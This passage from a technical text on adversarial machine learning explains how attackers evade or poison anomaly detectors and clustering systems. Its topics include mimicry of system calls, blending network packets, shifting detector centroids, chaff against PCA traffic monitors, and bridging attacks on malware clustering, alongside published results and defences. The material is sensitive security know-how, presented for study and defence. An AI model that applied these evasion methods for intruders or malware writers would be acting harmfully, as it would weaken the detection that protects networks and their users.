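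| Dataset | Neural network | Kernel ridge regression | Recursive feature machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing websites | 38.1% | 36.8% | 56.4% |
| Bank marketing | 80.8% | 85.6% | 66.2% |
| Adult (census records) | 61.3% | 45.4% | 33.7% |

Each method did best on one dataset. The figures include only the altered samples that satisfied the rules, so the models may have been tested on different samples. None of the experiments on images or tables measured an attack on working malware.

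## Anomaly detectors: imitation and gradual drift

An attacker can sometimes evade a two-class detector by sending something unlike anything in its training data, as in the one-feature SVM example with b = −0.1. But an anomaly detector flags whatever doesn't fit its model of normal data, so the attacker has to imitate normal data or, if the detector retrains on what it accepts, gradually move the model towards the attack.

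### Why being different doesn't help

If positive scores mean "flag", the score of a one-class SVM is

g(x) = ρ − Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ)

where the sum runs over support vectors, all of them normal samples, and ρ is a positive threshold that training determines. Suppose the only support vector is at 2, with a weight of 1, an RBF kernel with γ = 1, and ρ = 0.5. The detector accepts samples between 1.17 and 2.83 and flags everything else. Far from the data, the kernel value approaches zero and the score approaches ρ, so there is no empty region in which an attack could hide.

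Gradient descent on this score leads towards normal data even without the mimicry term that some attacks on two-class SVMs needed. However, the slope at −0.5 is only about −0.01, so a search that stops when progress is slow would end there.

A centroid detector, which flags any sample farther than r from the mean c of the normal data, is easier to analyze. The shortest path from a flagged sample x into the sphere of accepted samples is the straight line towards c, with length ‖x − c‖ − r. An attacker who doesn't know c can use the query searches for convex regions. Kloft and Laskov measured the distance to the sphere for 20 real exploits against web servers and found them only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside it. A short distance doesn't make imitation easy, though, because their features were based on three-byte strings and an attacker has to send bytes that still exploit the server.

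### Imitating a program's system calls

Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, studied detectors that monitor the programs on one computer. A program makes a system call whenever it asks the operating system to do something, such as open a file, send data over the network or start another program. Stephanie Forrest and colleagues had proposed recording a program's calls while nobody is attacking it and storing every sequence of six consecutive calls in a database. The detector then watches the program run and counts the sequences that aren't in the database. If an intruder takes over a mail client and makes it change the password file and then listen for network connections, many of the sequences will be new.

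For a small example, suppose a detector stores pairs of calls instead, and the normal pairs are open–read, read–write, write–close and close–open. An intruder wants to open a file and write to it. The pair open–write isn't in the database, so the detector raises an alarm. If he reads zero bytes from the file before writing, both pairs are normal and the file ends up as it would have without the read.

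Wagner and Soto refer to such a filler call as a no-op and argue that nearly every system call can serve as one. The intruder can also wait until the program reaches a point where his calls would look normal, or imitate the program's calls himself until he reaches one. He can replace a call with a different one that has the same effect. Almost all detectors of the time also ignored the arguments of system calls, so they could not distinguish opening the password file for writing from opening a harmless library for reading.

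Wagner and Soto used automata theory to search for such disguises systematically. They compared the set of sequences that the detector accepts with the set that achieves the intruder's goal. Mimicry is possible if the two sets overlap.

They tried this on pH, a detector by Anil Somayaji and Forrest, mainly because it was the only one whose full source code they could get. They modified an existing exploit script so that it still worked but pH did not detect it. One exploit against one detector is not enough to estimate a success rate, but it showed that a good record against ordinary attacks is little evidence that a detector will catch an intruder who has studied it.

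Wagner and Soto assume that the intruder knows how the detector works and can approximate its database by looking at other computers with the same software. Both assumptions seem fair for a widely used product. They also assume that he can take over the program without making any unusual system calls. That is often true of a buffer overflow, which redirects a running program without a system call, but a break-in can itself cause anomalies, particularly if it takes many steps. Detectors that check the arguments of calls are also harder to evade by imitation than those that check only the order of calls.

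### Blending into network traffic

Imitation also works against detectors that inspect network packets. PAYL, a detector that Ke Wang and Salvatore Stolfo introduced in 2004, learns how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs in normal packets and flags packets whose byte frequencies differ too much. Kloft and Laskov point out that PAYL is a centroid detector with its own distance function.

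Attackers already had polymorphic tools, which encrypt or rewrite an attack so that every copy looks different. The copies evade fixed signatures but still don't look like normal traffic. In *Polymorphic Blending Attacks*, Fogla, Sharif and colleagues (2006) also required each copy to match the byte statistics of normal packets.

As a toy example of matching, suppose there are only three byte values, and normal packets contain 50% a, 30% b and 20% c. The attack code has 4 a's, 6 b's and 6 c's. If the attacker can only add bytes, he has to pad the packet to 30 bytes so that the 6 c's make up 20% of it. If he first swaps a and c throughout the code, it has 6 a's, 6 b's and 4 c's. He then needs to add only 4 a's, for a packet of 20 bytes. A real packet also has to carry the instructions for reversing the swap, and their bytes count towards the frequencies too.

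Fogla and colleagues report that blended packets effectively evaded detectors based on byte frequencies. They class the attack as a form of mimicry.

An attacker can match the frequencies of single bytes fairly easily because the order of the bytes doesn't matter. If a detector counts pairs of adjacent bytes, each inserted byte breaks up one pair and creates two others, so the attacker can't adjust the counts independently. Fogla and Lee (2006), in *Evading Network Anomaly Detection Systems*, proved that finding the blend that best matches the normal profile is NP-complete in general. But they translated the problem into Boolean satisfiability and integer linear programming, for which good solvers exist that can find a nearly optimal blend.

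The proof gives a defender little protection, because the attacker only needs a blend that stays below the detector's threshold, not the best possible one. Kloft and Laskov consider the known approximations good enough in practice, at least for short byte strings. A defender can make imitation harder by using longer strings or by randomising which strings the detector checks. With randomisation, an attacker who knows what normal traffic looks like still doesn't know exactly what to match.

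### Moving the centroid

An attacker can instead poison the detector, as in the earlier centroid example, so that it later accepts the attack unaltered. The defences differ from those against imitation because the operator can control what the detector learns from.

Suppose the detector starts with n normal samples and a fixed radius r. The attacker knows the current centroid c and sends the point

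x = c + r·a

where a is the direction of his attack, with length 1. This point lies on the edge of the sphere, and no other point that the detector accepts would move the centroid farther in that direction.

If the detector keeps all its data, the k-th attack point enters an average over n + k points and moves the centroid by r/(n + k). After i points, the total shift is

r · [1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i)] ≤ r ln(1 + i/n)

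The inequality holds because 1/(n + k) is less than the area under the curve 1/x between n + k − 1 and n + k. For large n, the two sides are almost equal.

If each new point replaces an average one, n stays constant, so each attack point moves the centroid by r/n, and i attack points move it by exactly r·i/n.

An attack at distance d from the original centroid requires a shift of d − r. The table shows how many points this takes when n = 1,000.

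| Shift required | All data kept | Each point replaces an average one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18r | about 200 | 180 |
| r | about 1,700 | 1,000 |
| 2r | about 6,400 | 2,000 |
| 5r | about 147,000 | 5,000 |

The middle column agrees with a result by Blaine Nelson and Anthony Joseph (2006), who showed that the number of attack points needed grows exponentially with the shift. Kloft and Laskov proved both formulas, but they don't think the first formula is much use in practice, because a detector that never discards old data can't adapt when normal traffic changes.

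The exponential growth also makes a big difference only for attacks far outside the sphere. The most distant of the 20 web exploits was just 0.18 radii outside, and at that distance keeping all the data forces the attacker to send only about 10% more points.

Other rules for discarding old data don't solve the problem. Kloft and Laskov proved in 2010 that removing a random point causes the same shift, on average, as removing an average one. Removing the oldest point is no safer, since the attacker knows in advance which point will go.

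If the detector instead removes the new point's nearest neighbour, an attacker who sends many similar points would mostly replace his own. He can get around this by choosing, at each step, the point that moves the centroid farthest, given which point it will replace. Kloft and Laskov simulated this attack with 100 normal points in 2 to 100 dimensions. The centroid moved at a steady rate, which increased with the number of dimensions. In two dimensions it moved about as far as in a detector that keeps every point, but in 100 it moved farther than under the average-replacement rule.

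They then attacked the same kind of detector with real web requests. They recorded ten days of traffic at a German research institute and trained on 250 normal requests, with the radius set for a false positive rate of 0.1%. To get the 20 exploits accepted, the attacker had to replace between 2% and 35% of the training points, or 5 to 88 requests. The centroid moved about half as fast as the average-replacement formula predicts, partly because the attacker had to build each poisoning point from real byte strings. The formulas ignore that constraint, so they overestimate the attacker, which is safer for a defender than underestimating.

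### When the attacker sends only part of the traffic

So far the detector has received nothing but attack points, which is unrealistic for a busy server. Suppose each new training point comes from the attacker with probability ν and is otherwise normal. (This ν is unrelated to the one-class SVM's parameter of the same name.) When the centroid has shifted by D radii, an attack point pushes it r/n farther, while a normal point pulls it back by D·r/n on average. The two effects balance when

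ν = (1 − ν)D, or D = ν/(1 − ν)

With 5% of the traffic, the attacker can therefore expect to shift the centroid by no more than 0.053 radii, however long he continues. The limit rises to 0.25 radii with 20% of the traffic and to one radius with half. The 2r shift that took 2,000 points above now requires two thirds of the traffic. The limit applies to the average shift, but Kloft and Laskov showed that the variation around that average disappears as the training window and the number of points grow.

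This calculation assumes that the detector accepts every normal point. As the sphere moves, some normal points fall outside it, and the detector rejects them. They no longer pull the centroid back, so it moves faster. Kloft and Laskov therefore suggest monitoring the false positive rate and returning to a safe earlier state if it exceeds a limit α. The expected shift is then at most

(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

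With ν = 5% and α = 0.5%, this comes to 0.058 radii, hardly more than before.

For the 20 web exploits, the formula without false positives gives critical traffic shares of 5.5% to 15.2%. Simulations with 1,000 training points agreed well with these figures. The most distant exploit (predicted 15.2%) succeeded when the attacker controlled 16% of the traffic and failed at 14%. The nearest (predicted 5.5%) succeeded at 6% and failed at 4.5%.

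A share of 15% is hard to maintain on a popular website, but may take very little effort on a server that gets a few hundred requests a day. The false positive limit also needs tuning. If it is too low, the detector will hardly ever update, and an attacker might trigger alarms on purpose to stop it from adapting. In the experiments, a limit of 0.5% was high enough not to disrupt normal operation. To estimate the false positive rate reliably, Kloft and Laskov suggest holding new data back, for example for 24 hours, before training on them.

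The critical shares also assume that the attacker sends the exploit unaltered, but he could combine drift with imitation. With 5% of the traffic, he can move the centroid by about 0.05 radii, which leaves 0.13 radii for imitation to cover for the most distant exploit. An attacker with less than the critical share of traffic could therefore still evade the detector.

Another defence filters the training data. Gabriela Cretu and colleagues (2008) trained many small models on separate parts of the data and removed samples that some of these models classified as anomalous. This filtered out small amounts of attack traffic that had entered the data by accident. Kloft and Laskov object that an attacker who knows the small models can send samples that all of them classify as normal.

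### Slow poisoning of a traffic monitor

Some anomaly detectors model the relations between measurements instead of the distance from a centre. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied one that monitors a backbone network, which carries internet traffic between cities. Every five minutes, the detector records the traffic on all the links. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few directions in which these measurements vary most, and the detector treats the subspace they span as normal. It raises an alarm if the residual, the part of a measurement that lies outside this subspace, is too large.

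The attacker plans a denial-of-service attack, which floods a target with traffic. Beforehand, he adds irregular extra traffic, known as chaff, along the route the flood will take. This increases the variation in the direction of the flood, so PCA tilts the normal subspace towards it.

In a network with two links, normal traffic might have a variance of 9 on the first link and 1 on the second, with no correlation between them. A detector that keeps only the main direction of variation then keeps that of the first link. A flood that uses both links equally lies at 45° to this direction, so a flood of size 10 has a residual of 10·sin 45° = 7.1. If the attacker adds chaff with a variance of 8 in the direction of the flood, the main direction turns by 22.5° and the residual of the same flood falls to 3.8. With a threshold of 5, the detector catches the flood before the poisoning but misses it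 afterwards.

On Abilene, a US research network with 12 nodes, the PCA detector missed 4% of floods after training on clean data. Chaff that increased traffic on the affected links by an average of 4% doubled the miss rate, and an average increase of 10% raised it to 24%. Chaff was more effective if the attacker could see how busy his own link was and added more at busy times.

A sudden increase of 10% might attract attention, so in the Boiling Frog attack the attacker starts with a little chaff and adds more every week. The detector retrains on the previous week's traffic, discarding whatever it flags. *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) compared weekly growth rates of 1%, 2%, 5% and 15%. At the two faster rates, the miss rate rose significantly within a few weeks. The two slower rates took many weeks but were harder to notice. At 5% a week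 the amount of chaff doubles in about 14 weeks, while at 1% doubling takes well over a year.

The defence, called Antidote, replaces ordinary PCA with a robust version, PCA-Grid. Ordinary PCA finds the directions of greatest variance, which depends on squared deviations, so a few extreme measurements can determine the main direction. PCA-Grid uses a measure of spread that gives extreme values less influence. Antidote also sets its alarm threshold differently, because the usual formula doesn't suit PCA-Grid's residuals and would flag too much normal traffic.

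Nelson compared the PCA detector with Antidote by plotting each one's detection rate against its false positive rate at every threshold. Without poisoning, they did about equally well. When chaff increased the traffic by 10%, the PCA detector became much worse and Antidote only slightly worse. This comparison is a better test than the miss rate at one threshold, since poisoning can also change how many false alarms a threshold produces.

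PCA had blind spots even before poisoning. The traffic between Chicago and Los Angeles was so close to the normal subspace that a flood on that route left only a small residual. With PCA-Grid, residuals were high for nearly all routes, though traffic entering and leaving the network at Washington remained somewhat vulnerable. An attacker who can choose the route may therefore not need to poison the detector.

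### Autoencoders and other one-class detectors

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a sample into a few numbers and tries to reconstruct the sample from them. If it trains on normal data, it reconstructs normal samples well, and a detector can flag samples with a large error:

g(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² − t

Here x̂ is the reconstruction and t is the threshold. An autoencoder with only linear layers that minimises this squared error learns the same subspace as PCA, so the example with two links also applies to it. With nonlinear layers, the flat subspace becomes a curved surface.

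Both routes are open against such a detector. To imitate normal data, the attacker has to preserve the relations between features that the detector has learned, but he can otherwise depart from normal data as far as he likes. The PCA detector with two links, for example, accepts any sample on its main direction, even one with ten times as much traffic as any normal measurement, because the residual is zero. A centroid detector would reject that sample because it accepts only samples near the centre of the normal data. How far this holds for a nonlinear autoencoder depends on how well it reconstructs samples outside the range of its training data.

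If the autoencoder retrains on accepted samples, an attacker can also teach it to reconstruct samples increasingly similar to his attack. The formulas for the centroid don't apply here, because one training sample can change all the weights of a network at once. The limit on the attacker's share of the traffic doesn't apply either, since it depends on normal points pulling the centroid back by a known amount.

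For a few other methods, an operator can at least estimate how much poisoning an attack would take. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection*, a dissertation from Purdue University, derives the expected minimum number of poisoning samples for the one-class SVM and two density-based methods, DBSCAN and the local outlier factor. The local outlier factor compares how crowded a sample's surroundings are with those of its neighbours. The operator can make these estimates without knowing which attack is coming, and the dissertation checks them against the number of samples needed to hide actual anomalies in standard test data.

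## Hiding samples in an existing cluster

In the attacks so far, the attacker tried to lower a detector's score g(x). A clustering algorithm has no such score, so the attacker has to decide which grouping of the samples to aim for and how to produce it. *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?* (Biggio, Ariu et al., 2013) adapted the threat model for classifiers to clustering.

### A threat model without labels

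Ordinary clustering has no separate test phase. The algorithm groups all the data at once, including any samples the attacker has altered, so any attack that manipulates samples is causative in the Berkeley classification. There is also usually no malicious class for the attacker to keep a sample out of.

Biggio and colleagues therefore redefine an integrity violation. The attacker changes how the algorithm groups certain chosen samples, while the rest of the clustering stays nearly the same. For example, a malware writer whose programs end up in someone else's malware family may avoid getting a signature of his own, and the analysts have little reason to suspect anything if the other families look as they did before. (An attacker who wants to make the whole clustering useless violates availability instead, usually by poisoning.)

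An attacker can often get samples into the data easily. Analysts collect malware with honeypots, machines deliberately left open to infection, and anyone can send a program to one. The attacker can't change the samples that other people send, and he can change his own only in ways that keep them working.

Perfect knowledge also requires more than it did for classifiers. The attacker has to know the features, the algorithm, its starting parameters and the data, because the result depends on every sample. An attacker with limited knowledge might gather similar data by running his own honeypot.

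### Fringe clusters

The idea of hiding at the edge of a group came from research on surveillance. Dutrisac's master's thesis, *Counter-Surveillance in an Algorithmic World*, presents ways to subvert the algorithms that analyse surveillance data, including cluster analysis. Its "attackers" included people protecting their privacy or checking whether surveillance worked.

Dutrisac and Skillicorn (2008), in *Hiding clusters in adversarial settings*, described where the records of people with something to hide should lie. These people's activities make their records unusual, but their efforts to seem normal keep the records from being very unusual. The records therefore form a small cluster on the fringe of a normal one, rather than a lone outlier or a distant group. Many standard algorithms based on distance or convexity can't detect such a cluster, and Dutrisac and Skillicorn report that a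 few carefully chosen extra records easily subvert more sophisticated algorithms too. Skillicorn (2009) argued that the analysis has to keep adapting because both normal behaviour and the adversaries change.

In *Tips for Adversarial Analytics*, a later set of notes for practitioners, Skillicorn explains that k-means and density-based algorithms tend to absorb nearby points into the larger group. Hierarchical clustering may do better, because a small hostile group can appear as a branch that joins the dendrogram late, but it is too slow for most large datasets. He also thinks groups are easier to find than individuals, since people who plan together leave records that resemble each other. An adversary may not know what normal records look like, so he may produce ones that are suspiciously bland.

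### The obfuscation problem

A fringe cluster is a place to hide, and an obfuscation attack moves samples there or further in. Let D be the data the attacker doesn't control, A his original samples and A′ the altered ones. The algorithm f returns the clustering f(D ∪ A′). The attacker also chooses a target clustering T, in which the samples in D are grouped as they would be without him and his own samples are wherever he wants them. He then solves

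minimise d_c(T, f(D ∪ A′)) subject to d_s(A, A′) ≤ d_max

The distance d_s is the largest change to any one sample, max ‖aᵢ − aᵢ′‖₂, so every sample has the same budget.

The other distance, d_c, compares two clusterings. Comparing cluster numbers wouldn't work, because an algorithm may call the same group "cluster 1" in one run and "cluster 3" in the next. Biggio and colleagues compare pairs of samples instead. Let Y be a table with a row for each sample and a column for each cluster, with a 1 where the sample belongs to the cluster and a 0 elsewhere. The entry of YYᵀ for two samples is then 1 if they share a cluster and 0 if they don't, whatever the clusters are called. The co-membership distance is

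d_c(Y, Y′) = ‖YYᵀ − Y′Y′ᵀ‖_F

where the Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Each pair appears twice in the matrix, so if two clusterings disagree about p pairs, the distance is √(2p).

Suppose samples 1 and 2 form one cluster, samples 3 and 4 form another, and the attacker wants sample 5 to join the first. The target is {1, 2, 5} and {3, 4}. If sample 5 stays on its own, the result differs from the target on two pairs, and the distance is 2. If the attack accidentally merges everything into one cluster, sample 5 joins samples 1 and 2, but the result differs from the target on six pairs and the distance is 3.5, which is worse than if the attacker had done nothing. The formula therefore penalises unwanted changes to other clusters without a separate constraint.

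### Moving towards the nearest member

The output of a clustering algorithm jumps from one grouping to another as a sample moves, so d_c has no useful gradient. Biggio and colleagues used a simple heuristic for single linkage, an algorithm that security researchers have used widely. For each attack sample a, the attacker finds the nearest member d of the target cluster and moves a straight towards it:

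a′ = a + α(d − a), where α = min(1, d_max/‖d − a‖)

If a sample is at (0, 0), the nearest cluster member is at (3, 4), and the budget is 3, then the distance between them is 5 and α = 0.6. The sample moves 0.6 of the way, to (1.8, 2.4), which is at distance 2 from the cluster member. Whether it joins the cluster depends on where the analyst cuts the dendrogram. A cut at distance 2.5 includes the sample, but a cut at 1.5 leaves it out unless another sample lies in between.

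Aiming for the nearest member suits single linkage, which measures the distance between two clusters by their closest members. Under complete linkage, a sample at the near edge of a wide cluster might still not join it. Biggio and colleagues suggest that algorithms based on averages or densities may be more robust than single linkage to poisoning, but not necessarily to obfuscation.

### Hiding "3"s among "6"s

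They tested the heuristic on MNIST digits, using 330 images each of "0", "1" and "6" as the data and 100 images of "3" as the attack samples. All the images were fairly typical of their digit, so without an attack the algorithm found four clean clusters. The attacker had perfect knowledge and wanted the algorithm to find three clusters, with the "3"s grouped with the "6"s. Pixel values ran from 0 to 1, so a budget of 3 was equivalent to turning nine pixels from black to white, though the heuristic spread the change over many more.

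As the budget grew, the cluster of "3"s first split into two or three pieces. At a budget of roughly 3 to 4, the algorithm returned the three clusters the attacker wanted, and the altered images still looked a lot like "3"s. Above 4, a fourth cluster reappeared and some of the "3"s were separate again.

This last result is odd because a larger budget still allows all the smaller changes, so the best possible attack can't get worse as the budget grows. Biggio and colleagues attribute it to some of the altered "3"s, which at a budget of 3 to 4 lay between the two groups and linked the remaining "3"s to the "6"s. With a larger budget, these samples moved closer to the "6"s and the link broke. The heuristic overshot because it always uses the whole budget if the target is far enough away. An attacker with perfect knowledge could instead try several step lengths and keep the one that worked.

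A smarter attacker might move only a few samples into the gap and leave the rest unaltered. Biggio and colleagues mention this strategy but don't test it. The strategy would make the average change per sample a poor measure of security, because most of the hidden samples wouldn't have changed.

The experiment gave the defender an unrealistic advantage. The algorithm chose the cut that came closest to the clustering with unaltered "3"s, but a real analyst would never have seen that clustering. Without it, an analyst might not have separated the "3"s again above 4. The attacker also had advantages, knowing all the data and working with digits, which have none of the constraints of working files. The same paper includes a malware dataset but uses it only for poisoning, so it doesn't show that anyone could hide a working program this way.

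### When the centroids are fixed

Many systems run k-means once, keep the centroids and assign each new sample to the nearest one, rather than reclustering all the data whenever a sample arrives. These systems have a test phase, so an attacker can evade them in the ordinary sense, by altering a sample after the centroids are fixed.

Suppose a sample x belongs to the cluster with centroid μᵢ and the attacker wants it in the cluster with centroid μⱼ. Define

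g(x) = ‖x − μⱼ‖² − ‖x − μᵢ‖²

This is positive as long as x is closer to μᵢ. When one expands the squares, ‖x‖² cancels and leaves

g(x) = 2(μᵢ − μⱼ)·x + ‖μⱼ‖² − ‖μᵢ‖²

This is a linear classifier with w = 2(μᵢ − μⱼ), so the formula for the distance to a linear boundary applies:

distance = (‖x − μⱼ‖² − ‖x − μᵢ‖²) / (2‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖)

With centroids at (0, 0) and (6, 0), the boundary is the vertical line halfway between them. A sample at (1, 2) has squared distances of 5 and 29 to the centroids, so its distance to the boundary is (29 − 5)/(2 × 6) = 2.

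With more than two centroids, the shortest move toward one cluster may put the sample in another. If there is a third centroid at (3, 4), moving the sample slightly more than 2 to the right puts it in the third cluster instead of the second. The nearest place where it would join the second cluster is just past (3, 0.875), which is 2.29 away. The formula therefore gives only a lower bound on the distance to a particular cluster. If the attacker only wants the sample to leave its current cluster, the smallest of the distances to the other centroids' boundaries is exact. Each cluster's region is convex, so an attacker who doesn't know the centroids can use the query searches for convex regions.

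The centroids stay where they are, so no other sample changes cluster, and the attacker automatically meets the second half of the definition of an integrity violation. This stops being true if the system runs k-means again. If k-means had grouped the 100 hidden "3"s with the 330 "6"s, for example, the "3"s would have made up 23% of the cluster and pulled its centroid towards them. Chhabra, Roy and Mohapatra (2019) used this effect in *Suspicion-Free Adversarial Attacks on Clustering Algorithms*. In one test with k-means on 400 recordings of hand postures, altering a single sample caused five to change cluster, including the altered one.

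### Requests in a fog network

Some systems assign new samples to fixed centroids for a while and then regroup. *Mitigating Evasion Attacks in Fog Computing Resource Provisioning Through Proactive Hardening* (Salmi and Bogucka, 2026) studies one in fog computing, where small computers near the users do work that would otherwise go to a distant data centre. The system describes each request by five numbers, such as the computation it needs and the delay it can tolerate. It clusters past requests, matches each cluster to a virtual machine with suitable capacity, and sends each new request to the machine matched to the nearest centroid. When new requests no longer fit the clusters well, it clusters old and new requests together.

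The simulated attacker first sends fake requests to find pairs that are close together but land in different clusters, and uses these pairs to estimate the linear boundaries between clusters. He then alters other users' requests so that demanding ones go to machines with too little capacity. For each request, he uses projected gradient descent to minimise the squared distance to the target centroid minus half the squared distance to the original centroid. Without the factor of a half, this would be the linear score g above. The altered requests are later included when the requests are regrouped, and they shift the clusters. The evasion attack then becomes a poisoning attack, just as spam that evades a filter can become training data.

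In the simulation, the share of requests that missed their deadline or suffered too many transmission errors rose from 6% to 38%, then returned to 6% after adversarial training. Salmi and Bogucka don't separate the effects of misdirected requests from those of shifted clusters, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage was due to evasion. The attacker also wanted to overload the machines rather than hide anything, which is closer to an availability violation.

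They acknowledge that the setting helped the attacker, because the requests were spread evenly and the clusters were very close together. Splitting each of the five features into three levels gives 243 clusters, so a small change to a request often moves it into a different cluster. The defence also had an advantage, because it was trained using the same kind of search as the attack, with the same budget. Retraining PDF detectors on one attack had given little protection against others, and the simulation does not rule out the same weakness in this defence.

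### Deep clustering

k-means works poorly on raw photographs. Deep clustering models train a neural network without labels to map each image to a set of cluster probabilities, and then usually leave the network unchanged while it sorts new images. Attacks that rely on the algorithm regrouping the data don't work on such a model, as Chhabra, Sekhari and Mohapatra (2022), in *On the Robustness of Deep Clustering Models*, point out. They developed one for the test phase instead.

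Their attacker knows the dataset but not the model, and can query the model for its probabilities. If M(x) is the list of probabilities for an image x, he looks for a change δ that solves

maximise ‖M(x) − M(x + δ)‖ subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ d_max

This method needs no true labels because it assumes that the model originally grouped the image correctly, so moving it to another cluster is an error. The attacker trains a second neural network to produce δ for any image, and a third to distinguish altered images from real ones, which helps keep the changes inconspicuous.

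The table shows the results on STL-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes. NMI (normalised mutual information) measures how well the clusters match the true classes, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match.

| Model | NMI before | NMI after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPICE | 0.87 | 0.14 | 94% | 16% |
| RUC | 0.78 | 0.25 | 87% | 30% |
| CC | 0.76 | 0.03 | 85% | 12% |
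| NNM | 0.70 | 0.22 | 81% | 25% |
| SCAN | 0.67 | 0.16 | 79% | 22% |
| MiCE | 0.56 | 0.30 | 62% | 43% |

The attack also worked on RUC, a method designed to make deep clustering robust, though the attack needed larger changes there than on the other models. An anomaly detector placed in front of the models caught only 12% to 19% of the altered images, depending on the dataset.

These attacks moved images out of the right cluster but did not control which cluster they ended up in. Most of the altered images went to a few clusters, mainly the cat cluster for SPICE. That is enough to ruin the NMI, but an attacker who wants samples in a particular cluster needs a targeted version, which Chhabra and colleagues describe only briefly. They call the number of queries minimal, but it ranged from 2,150 to 11,360 batches of 256 images, or at least 550,000 images. Once trained, however, the network can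 alter any number of similar images without further queries.

They also attacked Face++, a commercial service that groups photographs by person. It returns only group labels, so they used CC as a surrogate, trained on the same collection of faces they used for the test. They uploaded 280 photographs of 28 people. Altering the photographs lowered the average NMI from about 0.97 to about 0.62, so the attack transferred to a system whose method they didn't know. But Face++ groups a whole album at once, and they altered every photograph in it, so the test doesn't show that an attacker could move a few altered faces into someone else's group without disrupting how the rest of the album is grouped.

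## Disrupting a whole clustering

An obfuscation attack has to leave most of the clustering unchanged. An attacker who only wants to make the clustering useless has an easier task, because any large change will do. Malware analysts can't write good signatures if the algorithm groups the samples into one enormous family or splits the real families into a hundred fragments. This attacker usually poisons the data by adding a few samples of his own.

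### A point in the gap

Suppose the data are the points 0, 0.5, 1, 5, 5.5 and 6 on a line, and the analyst cuts the dendrogram at 2.5. Single linkage finds two clusters, because the nearest members of the two groups, 1 and 5, are 4 apart. If the attacker adds a point at 3, which is 2 away from both, single linkage joins all seven points into one cluster. Dutrisac and Skillicorn had already described this trick, known as bridging.

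A chain of m added points has m + 1 links. With a cut at height h, each link can be at most h long, so the chain can close a gap of at most (m + 1)h. The analyst can force the attacker to use more points by lowering the cut, but a lower cut may also split real groups.

Under complete linkage, the point at 3 stays alone, because the farthest member of each group is 3 away. Adding more points cannot join the two groups at this cut, since complete linkage never puts two points more than 2.5 apart in the same cluster. But added points can still split a group. Suppose the attacker adds 1.2, 1.8 and 2.7. The point 1 merges first with 1.2, then with 1.8 and then with 2.7. The resulting cluster cannot merge with 0 and 0.5, because 2.7 is more than 2.5 away from 0, so 1 is separated from the rest of its original group.

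### The greedy attack on single linkage

Biggio and colleagues turned bridging into an optimisation problem in their 2013 paper on clustering. Let D be the original data, A′ the added samples and f_D the clustering of D ∪ A′ with the added samples left out of the result. The attacker solves

maximise d_c(f(D), f_D(D ∪ A′)) subject to |A′| ≤ m

Here d_c is the co-membership distance from the previous section, which equals √(2p) if two clusterings differ on p pairs of samples. Each feature of an added sample can take any value within a fixed range, such as the range of the original data.

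Finding the best set of m points would mean running the clustering algorithm a huge number of times. The attack therefore adds one point at a time and considers very few positions for it:

1. Cluster the current data and cut the dendrogram into k clusters.
2. Find the k − 1 links that the cut removed. Each link connects the nearest points of two clusters.
3. Take the midpoint of each link as a candidate.
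4. Add the candidate that increases d_c the most, then start again.

Step 4 still requires k − 1 runs of the algorithm for every added point. A faster version assumes that each candidate would merge the two clusters beside it, and calculates d_c without running the algorithm. Merging clusters of sizes a and b changes ab pairs, so this version tends to choose gaps between large clusters. A third version replaces the yes-or-no memberships with estimated probabilities.

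The versions that need less computation can be more effective. If a gap is 7 wide and the cut is at 2.5, adding a point at the midpoint leaves two gaps of 3.5, so nothing merges. The version that reruns the algorithm measures no benefit and tries another gap, even if two more points would have joined two very large clusters. The other versions may start on the wide gap anyway.

### Why the clusters fell apart

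As in the obfuscation experiment, the algorithm had an unrealistic advantage. After each added point, it chose the cut that gave the result closest to the original clustering, so the experiments measured the least damage the added points could cause.

In the example, this rule defeats the bridge at 3, because any cut between 0.5 and 2 restores the two groups. But if the second group is looser, with points at 5, 7.2 and 9.4, a cut above 2.2 merges everything and changes nine pairs. A cut just below 2 keeps the groups apart but breaks the second one into single points. This cut is the most favourable because it changes only three pairs.

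The same thing happened on real data. The table shows how many final clusters the worst-affected original cluster was spread across, averaged over five runs.

| Data and share of added points | Random points | Bridges, algorithm rerun | Bridges, merger assumed | Bridges, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, 20% | 1.15 | 2.40 | 3.75 | 3.85 |
| Malware, 5% | 1.00 | 1.49 | 2.41 | 2.76 |
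| Digits, 1% | 1.00 | 33.9 | 34.0 | 33.9 |

Each run of the malware test used 475 programs, described by six statistics of their web traffic, such as the average length of the addresses they requested. The two stronger attacks increased the number of clusters from about nine to between 20 and 25, although the paper also gives the starting number as three. The version that reran the algorithm was the least effective of the three, probably because it ignored the wide gaps.

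The digit test started from the same three clusters as the obfuscation experiment, "0", "1" and "6". Adding two images, or 0.2% of the data, raised the number of clusters from three to 100, the most the experiment allowed. This cap explains the figure of 34, since 100 clusters divided among three digits is about 33 each. The fragments were almost pure, so an analyst would have had far too many groups but few that mixed different digits.

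So few images could disrupt the whole clustering because each image is a point in 784 dimensions. Even images of the same digit lie fairly far apart in that space, so the midpoint between a "0" and a "6" may be closer to both than most "0"s are to one another. Any cut low enough to separate the two digits then also splits images of the same digit into different clusters.

Random points had no effect on the malware or digit clusters, because each became its own cluster. They did some damage to the artificial data, which had only two dimensions and a much larger share of added points. Someone testing with random noise would therefore have concluded that single linkage was safest on the digits, where it was most vulnerable to a deliberate attack.

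Biggio, Roli and colleagues (2014), in *Poisoning complete-linkage hierarchical clustering*, designed a separate attack for complete linkage and reported that it was effective on artificial data, malware and digits. A clustering algorithm can therefore resist a single bridge and still be vulnerable to other poisoning attacks.

### Poisoning a malware-clustering tool

The six traffic statistics were a simplification of a real system. In *Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering*, Biggio, Rieck and colleagues attacked Malheur, an open-source tool that runs malware in a sandbox and groups programs by what they do. Each feature records whether a program performed a certain action, such as a particular system call. Malheur then scales each feature vector to length 1, so that programs with many recorded actions can be compared with programs that have few.

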